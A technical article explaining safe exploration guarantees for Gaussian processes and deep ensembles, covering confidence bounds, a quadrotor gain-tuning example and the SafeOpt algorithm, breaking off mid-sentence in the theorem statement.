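# Safe exploration guarantees from Gaussian processes and from deep ensembles

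## What a safety guarantee during learning claims

Safe exploration is learning by trial while satisfying a safety constraint throughout the learning process. The problem arises wherever trials could damage or harm something, such as a robot or a patient. Gaussian processes and deep ensembles are two common kinds of statistical model in this work. For Gaussian processes, theorems bound the chance of any unsafe trial, provided that the unknown function meets a stated regularity condition. Deep ensembles, which consist of several neural networks, scale to larger problems but have no comparable theorem.

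### A drone with two gains

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) illustrate the difficulty with a small case in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. Their drone had to move one metre along one axis and settle there. A control law with two adjustable numbers, called gains, set how hard the drone pitched in response to its position and velocity. Each trial was a five-second flight that gave one noisy score for one pair of gains. The researchers laid out 10,000 candidate pairs on a grid and deliberately included positive gains, which certainly lead to crashes. They already had one pair, (−0.4, −0.4), that flew stably but badly, and the task was to find a better one without crashing.

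Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for finding the maximum of an unknown function in few evaluations, is a poor fit here because it favours informative trials, which usually lie far from anything tried so far. On the drone, it would have started with gains of (0.1, 0.1), where the uncertainty was largest, and those gains make the controller unstable.

Suppose the drone has flown well with a hundred different pairs. Those results alone imply nothing about pair 101, because for any finite set of measurements, some function fits them all and still drops sharply between them. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call the task "hopeless" without assumptions about the function. Every method in this field therefore assumes something about how sharply the function can vary, and its guarantee depends on that assumption.

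The simplest assumption is a known Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the function can change with its input. If one setting scores 10 points above the safety threshold, and the score can change by at most 100 points per unit of gain, then every setting within a distance of 0.1 is safe too. (With noisy measurements the margin is smaller, because nobody knows the score exactly.)

### The models

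A Gaussian process (GP) is a regression method that predicts a mean and a standard deviation at every input. It computes both from the data and a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the unknown function's values at two inputs are correlated. In the drone experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a kernel with a length-scale of 0.05 for each gain. With this kernel, the scores of two pairs that differ by 0.05 in one gain have a correlation of about 0.48. At a difference of 0.1 the correlation is about 0.14, and between the starting pair and (0.1, 0.1) it is practically zero. A good flight therefore reduces the uncertainty at nearby pairs but leaves the far corner of the grid as uncertain as before.

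For a fixed kernel, the GP's standard deviation depends on where the measurements were taken, not on the measured values. If the kernel assumes the function is smoother than it is, the standard deviation is too small, and surprising measurements do not increase it.

Each kernel also defines a family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Roughly, it contains the functions built by adding weighted copies of the kernel centred at different inputs. The RKHS norm measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. It is small for a gently varying function and large for one that swings sharply between inputs that are strongly correlated under the kernel, because building such a swing takes large weights of opposite sign. The theorems need a known upper bound *B* on this norm, which Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression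 under Non-Gaussian Noise*, describe as a limit on the function's complexity. This bound rules out the sudden plunge between two good flights.

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. The average of their predictions is the predicted mean, and the standard deviation, called the ensemble spread, estimates the model's uncertainty. A GP gives the same two outputs, so an ensemble can be used in the same safety test. Whether the true function lies within the range those outputs define is an open question.

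### The argument that the theorems share

Here $f$ is the unknown function, $h$ is the safety threshold, and $\mu_t(x)$ and $\sigma_t(x)$ are the model's mean and standard deviation at input $x$ after $t$ trials. The argument has three steps.

1. **A band that contains the truth.** Widen the mean by $\beta_t$ standard deviations on each side, where $\beta_t$ is the scaling factor. Establish that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function lies inside this band at all inputs and all times at once:

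$$P\big[\,|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

2. **A test of the worst case.** Try an input only if the lowest value in the band is still safe, that is, if $\mu_t(x)-\beta_t\sigma_t(x)\ge h$. The inputs that the algorithm currently certifies in this way form the safe set.

3. **The conclusion.** Whenever the band contains the truth, every input that passes the test is safe. The band contains the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$, so all trials are safe with at least that probability.

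Whether a setting passes can depend on β. If the threshold is 0 and a setting has a predicted score of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, its worst case is 1 with β = 2, so it passes. With β = 4 its worst case is −1, and the drone is not allowed to fly it. For a GP, β grows with *B*, with the noise, and with the information gain γ, which is the most that a given number of measurements can reveal about the function under the kernel.

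Control engineers make the same argument in different terms. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, describe it as deriving a set of possible models that contains the true system with high probability, then designing a controller that works for every model in the set. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the core of safe exploration as the search for a policy that is safe under the worst dynamics in a set of plausible models.

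Only the first step is statistical, so $1-\delta$ applies to the whole learning run. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs contain no unsafe trial, whether a run has ten trials or ten thousand. The theorem does not limit the number of unsafe trials in the remaining runs. Fiedler and colleagues stress that the probability concerns the noise in the measurements, while the true function is fixed. The 95% therefore refers to repeated learning runs on the same drone. It does not account for the chance that the engineer chose the wrong kernel or too small a *B*, and if either is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies, however small δ is.

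### Uniform and pointwise coverage

In the formula above, "for all" is inside the probability. Uniform coverage means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function lies inside the band at all inputs and times simultaneously. Pointwise coverage means that the true value lies inside the band at one given input with a stated probability.

A band with 95% pointwise coverage at 1,000 points misses the true value at about 50 of them. If we assume for simplicity that the errors at different points are independent, the probability that it misses none is $0.95^{1000}$, or about 5 in $10^{23}$. If upward and downward errors are equally likely, around 25 of the misses are dangerous, with the true value below the bottom of the band.

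On a finite grid, a wider band fixes this. Cutting the chance of a miss at each of the 1,000 points to 0.005% keeps the chance of any miss at or below 5%. For Gaussian errors, that takes a band of about 4.1 standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96, or roughly twice the width. In practice, errors at neighbouring gains are correlated, so a band tends to miss a whole patch of settings or none of it. A continuous range of inputs has infinitely many points, so dividing the 5% among them no longer works. Teutsch and colleagues handle that case with an extra assumption about the smoothness of the kernel.

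Pointwise coverage has a further problem, which arises even when the learner makes a single trial. The 95% applies to an input fixed before seeing the data, but a learning algorithm uses the band to choose its next input. Among settings near the threshold, it will tend to certify those where the band happens to lie too high, so the miss rate at the settings it tries can be well above 5%. Uniform coverage avoids this problem because it holds at every input, regardless of how the algorithm picks one.

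The standard deviation of a GP is by itself only a pointwise measure of uncertainty, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out. It takes a proof to find a β that makes the band uniform. (The drone flights used a fixed β = 2, which for a Gaussian error amounts to roughly 95% at one setting.)

In this literature, a model is well calibrated if its band, mean plus or minus β standard deviations, has uniform coverage. This is a stronger requirement than the usual one in machine learning, where "calibrated" means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, explicitly assume this property and note that any well-calibrated model will do for safety, which lets the theory cover neural networks. One can prove the property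 for a GP from the kernel and *B*, but for a deep ensemble the theorem assumes it.

### What exactly stays safe

"Safe with probability 95%" can refer to quite different things, depending on what the constraint covers.

In controller tuning, the guarantee covers each trial. A trial, which can be a whole flight, tests one setting and produces one safety value, which must stay above the threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) gives the example of a safety value equal to the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle along its path, so that one number summarizes the safety of the entire trajectory. The model then only has to relate a few parameters to that number, without predicting the motion itself. However, someone must reset the system between trials, and the resulting policy (the rule that maps states to actions) is specific to the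 task.

A stricter guarantee covers every state the system passes through while it learns. Here the unknown function is the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. An action can be harmless when the system takes it and still lead to a state from which a crash is unavoidable, so a safety test must also cover the states that follow. In their work on reinforcement learning, Berkenkamp and colleagues require the system to stay inside a region of attraction, a set of states from which the current policy returns the system to its goal without leaving the set. A self-driving car, for example, must still be able to return to driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane after any exploratory manoeuvre.

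Much recent work instead limits an expected total cost. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem in which a policy must maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost below a budget. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses the CMDP for its flexibility and requires the constraint to hold in every learning episode, not just for the final policy. But an expectation is an average over many possible runs of the same policy, so a single run can exceed the budget even when the constraint holds. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 10 in one episode out of a hundred and no cost otherwise has an expected cost of 0.1. This is within a budget of 0.2, but the cost in the bad episode is fifty times the budget.

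A CMDP guarantee therefore involves two kinds of chance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the learner deploys has an expected cost within the budget, but individual episodes can still exceed it. Since costs are never negative, at most a tenth of a policy's episodes can cost ten times the budget or more, which is a loose limit. The guarantee keeps practically every episode within the budget only when the budget is zero, because non-negative costs can average zero only if practically every episode costs nothing.

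### Why learning must start from something safe

Before the first flight, a GP has no data. Its mean on the drone grid was zero everywhere and the threshold was also zero, so the bottom of the band was below the threshold at all 10,000 pairs. No setting passes the test, so learning cannot begin unless the first trial is known to be safe from some source other than the model.

This starting point depends on what the guarantee covers. Sui and colleagues assume a "seed" set with at least one setting known to be safe. For robots, such a setting often comes from a simulation or an engineer's knowledge, and it may perform poorly. Where every state must be safe, the starting point is a policy that stabilises the system in a small region around the goal but need not work elsewhere. In a CMDP, it is a cautious policy that meets the budget under every model still plausible before online learning starts.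 Wendl and colleagues obtain such policies from previously recorded data or simulators.

The starting controller must also perform better than the safety threshold by some margin. In the drone experiments, the researchers could not set the threshold equal to the starting controller's performance, because then no neighbouring setting could have qualified as safe and the safe set would never have grown. A safe method that certifies settings outward from the starting region will not reach a second region of good settings if a wide strip of unsafe ones lies between them.

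### Safety and exploration are separate guarantees

A learner can avoid crashing by always flying (−0.4, −0.4), but it will never improve. The stronger theorems therefore guarantee both safety and exploration. The safety guarantee is that all trials satisfy the constraint, and the exploration guarantee is that learning reaches a near-optimal safe solution after a finite number of trials. Sui and colleagues define "near-optimal" as within a chosen accuracy ε of the best setting that can be reached safely from the seed set. They do not use the best setting overall because an algorithm that learns the function only to accuracy ε cannot certify every safe setting.

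The safety guarantee requires only a band that contains the truth. A very wide band meets this requirement, but then nothing beyond the starting point would pass the safety test. The exploration guarantee requires the band to shrink as data come in. For GPs with common kernels, there is a proof that it does, because the information gain grows more slowly than the number of measurements. This also gives a bound on how many trials are necessary. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that for statistical models in general, it is often unclear whether the band shrinks quickly enough, so they state their safety result for any well-calibrated model but their exploration result only for GPs.

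## How a kernel assumption becomes a confidence bound

For a GP, the kernel and the norm bound *B* are enough to prove that a certain confidence band has uniform coverage. Without measurement noise, the proof takes a few lines and involves no probability. Noise makes the proof harder, mainly because the learner chooses its inputs after seeing earlier results.

### The mean and variance of a Gaussian process

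Suppose the learner has tried inputs $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and recorded scores $y_1,\dots,y_t$, each equal to $f(x_s)$ plus noise $\varepsilon_s$. Let $K_t$ be the $t\times t$ matrix of kernel values between the tried inputs, $k_t(x)$ the vector of kernel values between those inputs and a new input $x$, and $\lambda$ the noise variance that the model assumes. The GP's mean and variance at $x$ are

$$\mu_t(x)=k_t(x)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}y_{1:t},\qquad \sigma_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_t(x)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}k_t(x).$$

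The mean is a weighted sum of the recorded scores. The variance starts at $k(x,x)$ and falls with every measurement at a correlated input.

In the drone example, with $k(x,x)=1$, suppose that a single noise-free flight scored 1.5. If another pair of gains differs from the flown pair by 0.05 in one gain, the correlation between their scores is 0.48, so the predicted score for the new pair has a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.88. At a difference of 0.1, the mean is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.99.

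The usual derivation of these formulas treats $f$ as a random draw from the GP. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) instead treats $f$ as fixed and the GP prior as "only an aid to algorithm design". The formulas still make sense because kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function to data without a prior over functions, gives the same mean.

### The bound without noise

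The derivation uses two facts. The reproducing property, which gives the RKHS its name, is that a function's value at $x$ equals its inner product with the kernel centred at $x$, or $f(x)=\langle f,k(\cdot,x)\rangle$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the absolute value of an inner product by the product of the two norms.

Without noise, $\lambda=0$ and the mean is $\sum_i w_i f(x_i)$ with weights $w=K_t^{-1}k_t(x)$. Applying the reproducing property to $f(x)$ and to each $f(x_i)$ gives

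$$f(x)-\mu_t(x)=\Big\langle f,\;k(\cdot,x)-\sum_i w_i\,k(\cdot,x_i)\Big\rangle .$$

The squared norm of the right-hand function works out to $k(x,x)-k_t(x)^\top K_t^{-1}k_t(x)$, which is exactly $\sigma_t^2(x)$. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le \|f\|_k\,\sigma_t(x)\le B\,\sigma_t(x).$$

So the scaling factor β is simply *B*. The inequality holds at every input, however the learner chose its measurements.

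*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) interprets $\sigma_t(x)$ as the worst-case error at $x$ among all functions of norm 1. The bound is therefore tight in the sense that some function of norm *B* is zero at every measured input and still reaches $B\sigma_t(x)$ at $x$.

If the measured values are not all zero, a narrower band is possible. The proof in *A probabilistic Taylor expansion with Gaussian processes* (2021) uses the sharper bound $\|f-\mu_t\|\,\sigma_t(x)$. Since the noise-free mean is the function of smallest norm through the data, $\|f-\mu_t\|^2=\|f\|^2-\|\mu_t\|^2$. For a given bound on $\|f\|$, a larger $\|\mu_t\|$ therefore gives a smaller bound on $\|f-\mu_t\|$.

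With *B* = 2 and a safety threshold of 0, the pair at a distance of 0.05 from the one the drone flew has a band from about −1.03 to 2.48. The band extends below the threshold, so that pair fails the safety test. To pass, a pair must be within about 0.024 of the flown one. The sharper bound replaces 2 with $\sqrt{4-2.25}\approx 1.32$ and extends this distance to about 0.035.

### What noise and adaptive choices add

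With noise, the error has two parts. The first is a smoothing error, which occurs even if all the noise terms happen to be zero, because the GP no longer passes exactly through the data. Chowdhury and Gopalan use the same two facts to show that this error is still at most $B\sigma_t(x)$. The second is the noise error, $k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\varepsilon_{1:t}$, which is a weighted sum of the noise terms.

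If an engineer fixes all inputs in advance, the weights are fixed too, and the noise error at $x$ is a sum of independent terms. The standard deviation of this sum is at most $(R/\sqrt{\lambda})\,\sigma_t(x)$, where *R* measures the size of the noise. Covering many inputs at once widens the band only slightly. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) state in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* that standard bounds for such designs grow only logarithmically with the number of measurements if the kernel is regular enough.

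A safe learner picks each setting after seeing the earlier scores, so the weights depend on the noise. For example, if it repeats a borderline flight until the average score clears the threshold, it averages out noise that lowers the score but stops before averaging out noise that raises it.

Chowdhury and Gopalan prove a bound that allows for this. They assume that $f$ has RKHS norm at most *B*, and that the noise is *R*-sub-Gaussian given the past, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation *R*. Noise that always lies between −*R* and *R* with mean zero qualifies. With λ slightly above 1 and $k(x,x)\le 1$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all inputs and all times at once:

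$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\Big(B+R\sqrt{2(\gamma_t+1+\ln(1/\delta))}\Big)\,\sigma_t(x).$$

### The idea of the proof

Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the noise error by the product of $\sigma_t(x)/\sqrt{\lambda}$ and a number $N_t$ that depends on the noise and the tried inputs but not on $x$. A bound on $N_t$ therefore bounds the noise error at every input at once, even in a continuous range. $N_t$ is "self-normalised", meaning that it measures the accumulated noise relative to a quantity built from the same inputs, so it stays moderate as data accumulate.

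What remains is to bound $N_t$ at all times. Picture a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each noise term. For a fixed function $g$, the stake on trial $s$ is $g(x_s)$, and the wealth after $t$ trials is

$$M_t^g=\exp\Big(\sum_{s\le t}\varepsilon_s\,g(x_s)-\tfrac{R^2}{2}\sum_{s\le t}g(x_s)^2\Big).$$

Because the learner picks $x_s$ before the noise $\varepsilon_s$ arises, the sub-Gaussian assumption ensures that the gambler's expected wealth never rises, however the learner uses past observations. A process with this property is called a supermartingale.

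No single $g$ is right for all possible noise sequences, so Chowdhury and Gopalan average the wealth over functions $g$ drawn from the GP itself. The GP prior serves here purely as a device in the proof. For *R* = 1 and an invertible $K_t$, the average has a closed form:

$$M_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det(I+K_t)}}\;\exp\big(\tfrac12 N_t^2\big).$$

A wealth that starts at 1, never turns negative and never rises in expectation has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the wealth therefore stays below $1/\delta$ at all times, and taking logarithms gives $N_t^2\le 2\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\det(I+K_t)$ for every $t$. Here $\tfrac12\ln\det(I+K_t)$ is the information gain from the actual measurements, and $\gamma_t$ is its largest possible value.

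The "+1" in the theorem comes from a little artificial noise that Chowdhury and Gopalan add to the proof. They add it as a technical fix, because $K_t$ is no longer invertible when a learner tries the same input twice.

### A worked value, and the noise convention behind it

Many later works write the scaling factor without *R*:

$$\beta=B+\sqrt{2\big(\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

For *B* = 2, γ = 20 and δ = 0.01, this is $2+\sqrt{2(20+1+4.6)}\approx 9.2$.

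The formula is correct only if λ, the noise variance in the GP formulas, equals the true noise variance. In general, the square root is multiplied by $R/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which equals 1 in this case. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses this convention to model dynamics and replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(d_x/\delta)$ to cover all $d_x$ state coordinates together. Mixing conventions is dangerous. If an engineer leaves λ at 1 when the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and uses the formula without *R*, the noise part of the band is three times too narrow.

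Most of the 9.2 comes from γ. Tightening δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises β only to 9.5, whereas doubling γ to 40 raises it to about 11.6. Compared with the β = 2 of the drone flights, 9.2 is 4.6 times as wide. Since the standard deviation at a repeatedly tried setting falls roughly with the square root of the number of repeats, matching the narrower band would take about 21 times as many flights. (A wrong or unknown *B* is a separate problem, which comes up with SafeOpt in practice.)

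### Earlier and later bounds

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved the first bound of this kind. They needed it for GP-UCB, an optimisation algorithm that always tries the input with the highest upper edge of the band. In the notation used here, their factor is

$$\sqrt{2B^2+300\,\gamma_t\,\ln^3(t/\delta)},$$

and they assumed noise with a fixed upper limit. With the same *B*, γ and δ as above, this comes to about 2,200 after 100 trials, against 9.2. Measured by growth rates, Chowdhury and Gopalan's advance looks small. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) notes that it improved the resulting performance bounds only by logarithmic factors. For a safety test, a factor of more than 200 decides whether the band is of any use.

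An even better bound already existed. Fiedler and colleagues derive it from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which appeared several years before Chowdhury and Gopalan's paper, and remark that machine learning researchers have rarely used it:

$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+K_t/\lambda\big)+2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

This version has no "+1", and it replaces the maximum information gain with the information in the measurements taken. The difference matters for a cautious learner because its early trials cluster around the starting point. With λ = 1 and *R* = 1, a hundred repeats of a single setting carry only 2.3 units of information, so β is about 5.7 for *B* = 2 and δ = 0.01. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound from the same source in a safe optimisation algorithm, with *B* estimated from data.

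Other recent work changes the bound's assumptions about the noise or the inputs. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives a "Bernstein-like" inequality that uses a running upper estimate of the noise variance, where older inequalities of this type need a constant fixed in advance. This should help most when the noise is much weaker in some regions than in others. Hu and Simchi-Levi also list a 2026 result by Chen and colleagues that removes the penalty for regularisation under additional assumptions about the inputs.

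In 2021, Vakili and colleagues posed the open problem of whether a better proof could remove the $\sqrt{\gamma}$. Hu and Simchi-Levi show that no proof can do so for a bound meant to cover every kernel. They construct a kernel on a two-dimensional domain and an adaptive rule for choosing inputs. Under Gaussian noise, with probability at least 6/11, the error at one prespecified point is at least a constant times $\big(B+(R/\sqrt{\lambda})\sqrt{\gamma}\big)\sigma$. The existing width is therefore optimal up to a constant for that kernel. The question is still open for the two most common families, the squared exponential and Matérn kernels. Because the input rule is designed to make the error large, the result does not show that an ordinary safe learner comes close to the worst case.

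### Why a credible interval is a different claim

The Bayesian reading of the same μ and σ treats $f$ as a random draw from the GP prior. If that assumption holds and the noise is Gaussian, then, given the data, $f(x)$ is normal with mean $\mu_t(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$, so $\mu_t(x)\pm1.96\,\sigma_t(x)$ is a 95% credible interval. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) describes the posterior variance as an average-case error under this reading, and proves that it can also be interpreted as a worst-case error for fixed functions.

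A credible band can also cover all inputs and times at once. Srinivas and colleagues prove that on a finite grid $D$ the factor $\sqrt{2\ln(|D|\,t^2\pi^2/(6\delta))}$ is enough. For the drone's 10,000 pairs, after 100 trials and with δ = 0.01, that is about 6.9. The factor does not depend on *B* or γ. The band remains valid when inputs are chosen adaptively, because the Bayesian conditions on the recorded scores, and once those are known the tried inputs are no longer random.

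The frequentist probability is over repeated runs on one fixed function, and the bound holds for every function of norm at most *B*. The Bayesian probability averages over functions drawn from the prior as well as runs, so the band can fail in nearly every run on particular functions, provided those functions are rare under the prior. A company that tunes thousands of varied drones might accept that if it had good reason to believe the prior. Someone with a single drone has one fixed function, and it could be one on which the band nearly always fails.

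Neither claim implies the other. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a function drawn from a GP almost surely has an infinite norm in the kernel's own RKHS, because random draws are rougher than RKHS functions. If the 10,000 scores on the drone's grid were a draw from the prior, the smoothest RKHS function through them would typically have a norm of about 100, the square root of the number of grid points. On a grid of a million points, the norm would be about 1,000. A function that is typical under the Bayesian assumption therefore far exceeds the bound *B* = 2. Kanagawa and colleagues argue that the two sets of assumptions are still compatible, since under suitable conditions GP draws belong to a slightly larger RKHS. But a bound proved for the original RKHS does not automatically hold for the larger one.

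### How fast the information gain grows

The information gain is

$$\gamma_t=\max_{x_1,\dots,x_t}\tfrac12\ln\det(I+K_t/\lambda).$$

Each measurement contributes $\tfrac12\ln(1+\sigma^2/\lambda)$, where σ is the standard deviation at that input just before the measurement. Measurements in new regions therefore contribute much more than those in familiar ones. If the noise has a tenth of the standard deviation of the function values, a measurement in an entirely new region adds about 2.3. Nine such measurements add up to more than the γ = 20 of the worked example.

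The number of "new regions" depends on the kernel and the input dimension $d$. The squared exponential kernel describes extremely smooth functions. Matérn kernels have a parameter ν, and a smaller ν allows rougher functions.

| Kernel | Upper bound on the growth of γ over *T* measurements |
|---|---|
| Linear | $d\log T$ |
| Squared exponential | $(\log T)^{d+1}$ |
| Matérn, Srinivas and colleagues | $T^{\,d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))}\log T$ |
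| Matérn, newer rate cited by Hu and Simchi-Levi | $T^{\,d/(2\nu+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors |

For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, the newer rate is $T^{0.29}$ in two dimensions, $T^{0.67}$ in ten and $T^{0.8}$ in twenty, so with a hundred times as much data, γ grows by a factor of roughly 4, 22 and 40 respectively. The squared exponential's rate is only a power of a logarithm, which grows more slowly once *T* is large enough, but it is no help in ten dimensions with 10,000 measurements. There $(\log T)^{11}$ is about $4\times10^{10}$, whereas γ could only grow in proportion to *T* even if every measurement were in a new region.

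This growth also limits exploration. Chowdhury and Gopalan show that the standard deviations at the tried inputs add up to at most $\sqrt{4(T+2)\gamma_T}$, so their average shrinks whenever γ grows more slowly than *T*. The half-width of the band is β times larger, and β itself grows like $\sqrt{\gamma}$, so the average half-width is roughly proportional to $\gamma_T/\sqrt{T}$. This argument therefore shows that the band narrows only when γ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. For Matérn kernels and the newer rate, that requires $d<2\nu$, so with ν = 2.5 the argument works in four dimensions but not in five. The safety guarantee is unaffected, but in five dimensions this argument no longer supports the exploration guarantee.

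### The cost of exact computation

The theorem applies to the exact mean and variance, and both involve a matrix with one row and one column per measurement. This matrix is manageable for an experiment with two gains and a few dozen flights. But a robot that records 1,000 state transitions per episode has 25,000 data points after 25 episodes, so its matrix has 25,000 rows and 25,000 columns.

- The kernel matrix then has 625 million entries. At 8 bytes each, in double precision, it takes up 5 GB.
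- A Cholesky factorisation, the standard way to solve the equations, takes about $n^3/3$ operations, or $5\times10^{12}$. A processor that sustains $10^{12}$ operations per second needs about five seconds.
- After that, each mean costs only about 50,000 operations, because the product $(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}y_{1:t}$ is the same for every query. Each variance requires solving a triangular system, which takes about $n^2$, or 625 million, operations.

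The variance queries are the bottleneck in planning. A planner that compares 1,000 candidate action sequences of 50 steps needs 50,000 variances per decision. Computing them takes about $3\times10^{13}$ operations, six times as many as the factorisation, and half a minute on the same processor. Doubling the data would quadruple the memory and the operations per variance, and multiply the operations for the factorisation by eight. If the state coordinates need different kernels, each coordinate also needs its own matrix.

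Sparse approximations cut these costs by summarising the data through a smaller set of *m* representative inputs, often called inducing points. With *m* = 500, a variance takes on the order of $m^2$ = 250,000 operations, some 2,500 times fewer. But the theorem does not cover the approximate mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$. Both uses of Cholesky's output in the safety test, the centre of the band and its width, now differ from the quantities in the proof. All that remains is

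$$|f(x)-\tilde\mu(x)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x)+|\mu(x)-\tilde\mu(x)|.$$

Restoring the guarantee requires a proven limit on the difference between the two means and a proof that $\tilde\sigma$ understates σ by at most a known factor. Without these, an approximation that understates the uncertainty between its representative inputs could certify an unsafe setting as safe, even if the kernel and *B* are correct.

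The theorem still holds if the learner saves computation by discarding some results, provided it decides whether to keep each one before measuring it. The retained data then satisfy the same assumptions as a full data set, and the bound applies to an exact GP fitted to them alone, although the standard deviation is larger. The decision must not depend on the score, because discarding disappointing flights as outliers reintroduces the bias that the martingale argument rules out.

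## SafeOpt: tuning a system without trying an unsafe setting

In 2015, Sui and colleagues used the confidence band to build a search procedure called SafeOpt. It looks for the best setting on a finite list and tries only settings that it has already certified as safe. Besides the list, it needs a kernel, the scaling factor β, the safety threshold *h*, a seed set of safe settings and a Lipschitz constant *L*.

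### One round of the algorithm

Each round begins by updating an interval for every setting. The GP gives the band $Q_t(x)=\mu_{t-1}(x)\pm\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x)$, and SafeOpt keeps only the part of it that also lies in all earlier bands:

$$C_t(x)=C_{t-1}(x)\cap Q_t(x).$$

For a seed setting, the initial interval runs from *h* upwards. For any other setting it is the whole real line. The intersection uses up none of the failure probability, because uniform coverage already places the true function in all the bands at once. It also means that the lower end $\ell_t(x)$ never falls and the upper end $u_t(x)$ never rises, so a certified setting stays certified. (If an intersection ever turns out empty, at least one band has missed the truth.)

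Next, the algorithm extends the safe set. A setting $x'$ joins if some setting $x$ that is already in the set has a high enough lower bound:

$$\ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two. Take a single adjustable number between 0 and 3, a threshold of 0 and *L* = 2. If the seed is at 0 and its lower bound is 0.6, every point within 0.6/2 = 0.3 is safe. This certificate doesn't depend on the GP's band at the new points, which may still extend below the threshold.

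The algorithm then picks out two groups of safe settings worth trying. Potential maximisers have an upper bound at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set, so any of them could still be the optimum. Potential expanders might enlarge the safe set if their true score were as high as their upper bound, which means $u_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$ for some uncertified $x'$.

Finally, SafeOpt tries whichever setting in either group has the widest interval. Suppose the interval is 0.6 to 0.8 at the seed and −0.4 to 1.2 at the setting 0.3. Both settings are potential maximisers, and both are potential expanders because a score of 0.8 at the seed would certify points up to 0.4 and a score of 1.2 at 0.3 would certify points up to 0.9. The widths are 0.2 and 1.6, so of these two SafeOpt tries 0.3. A safe setting in neither group gets no further trials, however uncertain its score is. Once every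 interval in both groups is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε, the search can stop and return the setting with the highest lower bound.

### How far the safe set can grow

Suppose the true score is 0.7 at the seed, rises to 0.9 at a setting of 0.3, and then falls in a straight line to 0 at a setting of 1. Settings between 1 and 1.4 are unsafe. Beyond a setting of 1.4, the score climbs again and reaches 1.4 at a setting of 2.1. The safe set might grow as shown in the table below. If the measurements are noisy, some rows may represent several trials.

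| Setting measured | Lower bound there | Distance certified | New edge of the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The second measurement adds more than the first because the score at 0.3 is higher. Later steps shrink because the score is approaching the threshold, and the edge never passes 1.

The search cannot jump the gap either. A certificate that reached from the left side to the right would also cover every setting in between, because those are closer. Some of those settings are unsafe, so a correct *L* rules out such a certificate however narrow the gap is, even with more data or better sensors. The search therefore ends near 0.3 with a score of 0.9, although 2.1 would give 1.4. With a seed at 2.1, the same algorithm would have found the better region and missed the worse one.

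Sui and colleagues include this limit in their definition of success. Starting from a safe set *S*, they add every $x'$ for which some $x$ in *S* satisfies $f(x)-\varepsilon-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$. They repeat this step until there are no new points to add, and call the result the reachable set $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The benchmark $f^*_\varepsilon$ is the highest score in that set. In the example with ε = 0.1, the reachable set ends at about 0.92, where the score has dropped to 0.1.

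### The theorem

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The list of settings is finite, and the seed set contains at least one setting and only safe ones.
- The function has a bounded RKHS norm, and the bound is known.
- The function is Lipschitz continuous with the known constant *L*.
- The noise has mean zero given the past and never exceeds a fixed limit.
- β comes from the bound of Srinivas and colleagues, computed for the chosen δ.

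Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, both of the following hold:

$$f(x_t)\ge h\ \text{ for all } t\ge 1,\qquad f(\hat x_t)\ge f^*_\varepsilon-\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } t\ge t^*.$$

Here $\hat x_t$ is the setting with the highest lower bound after *t* rounds, and $t^*$ is the smallest whole number that satisfies

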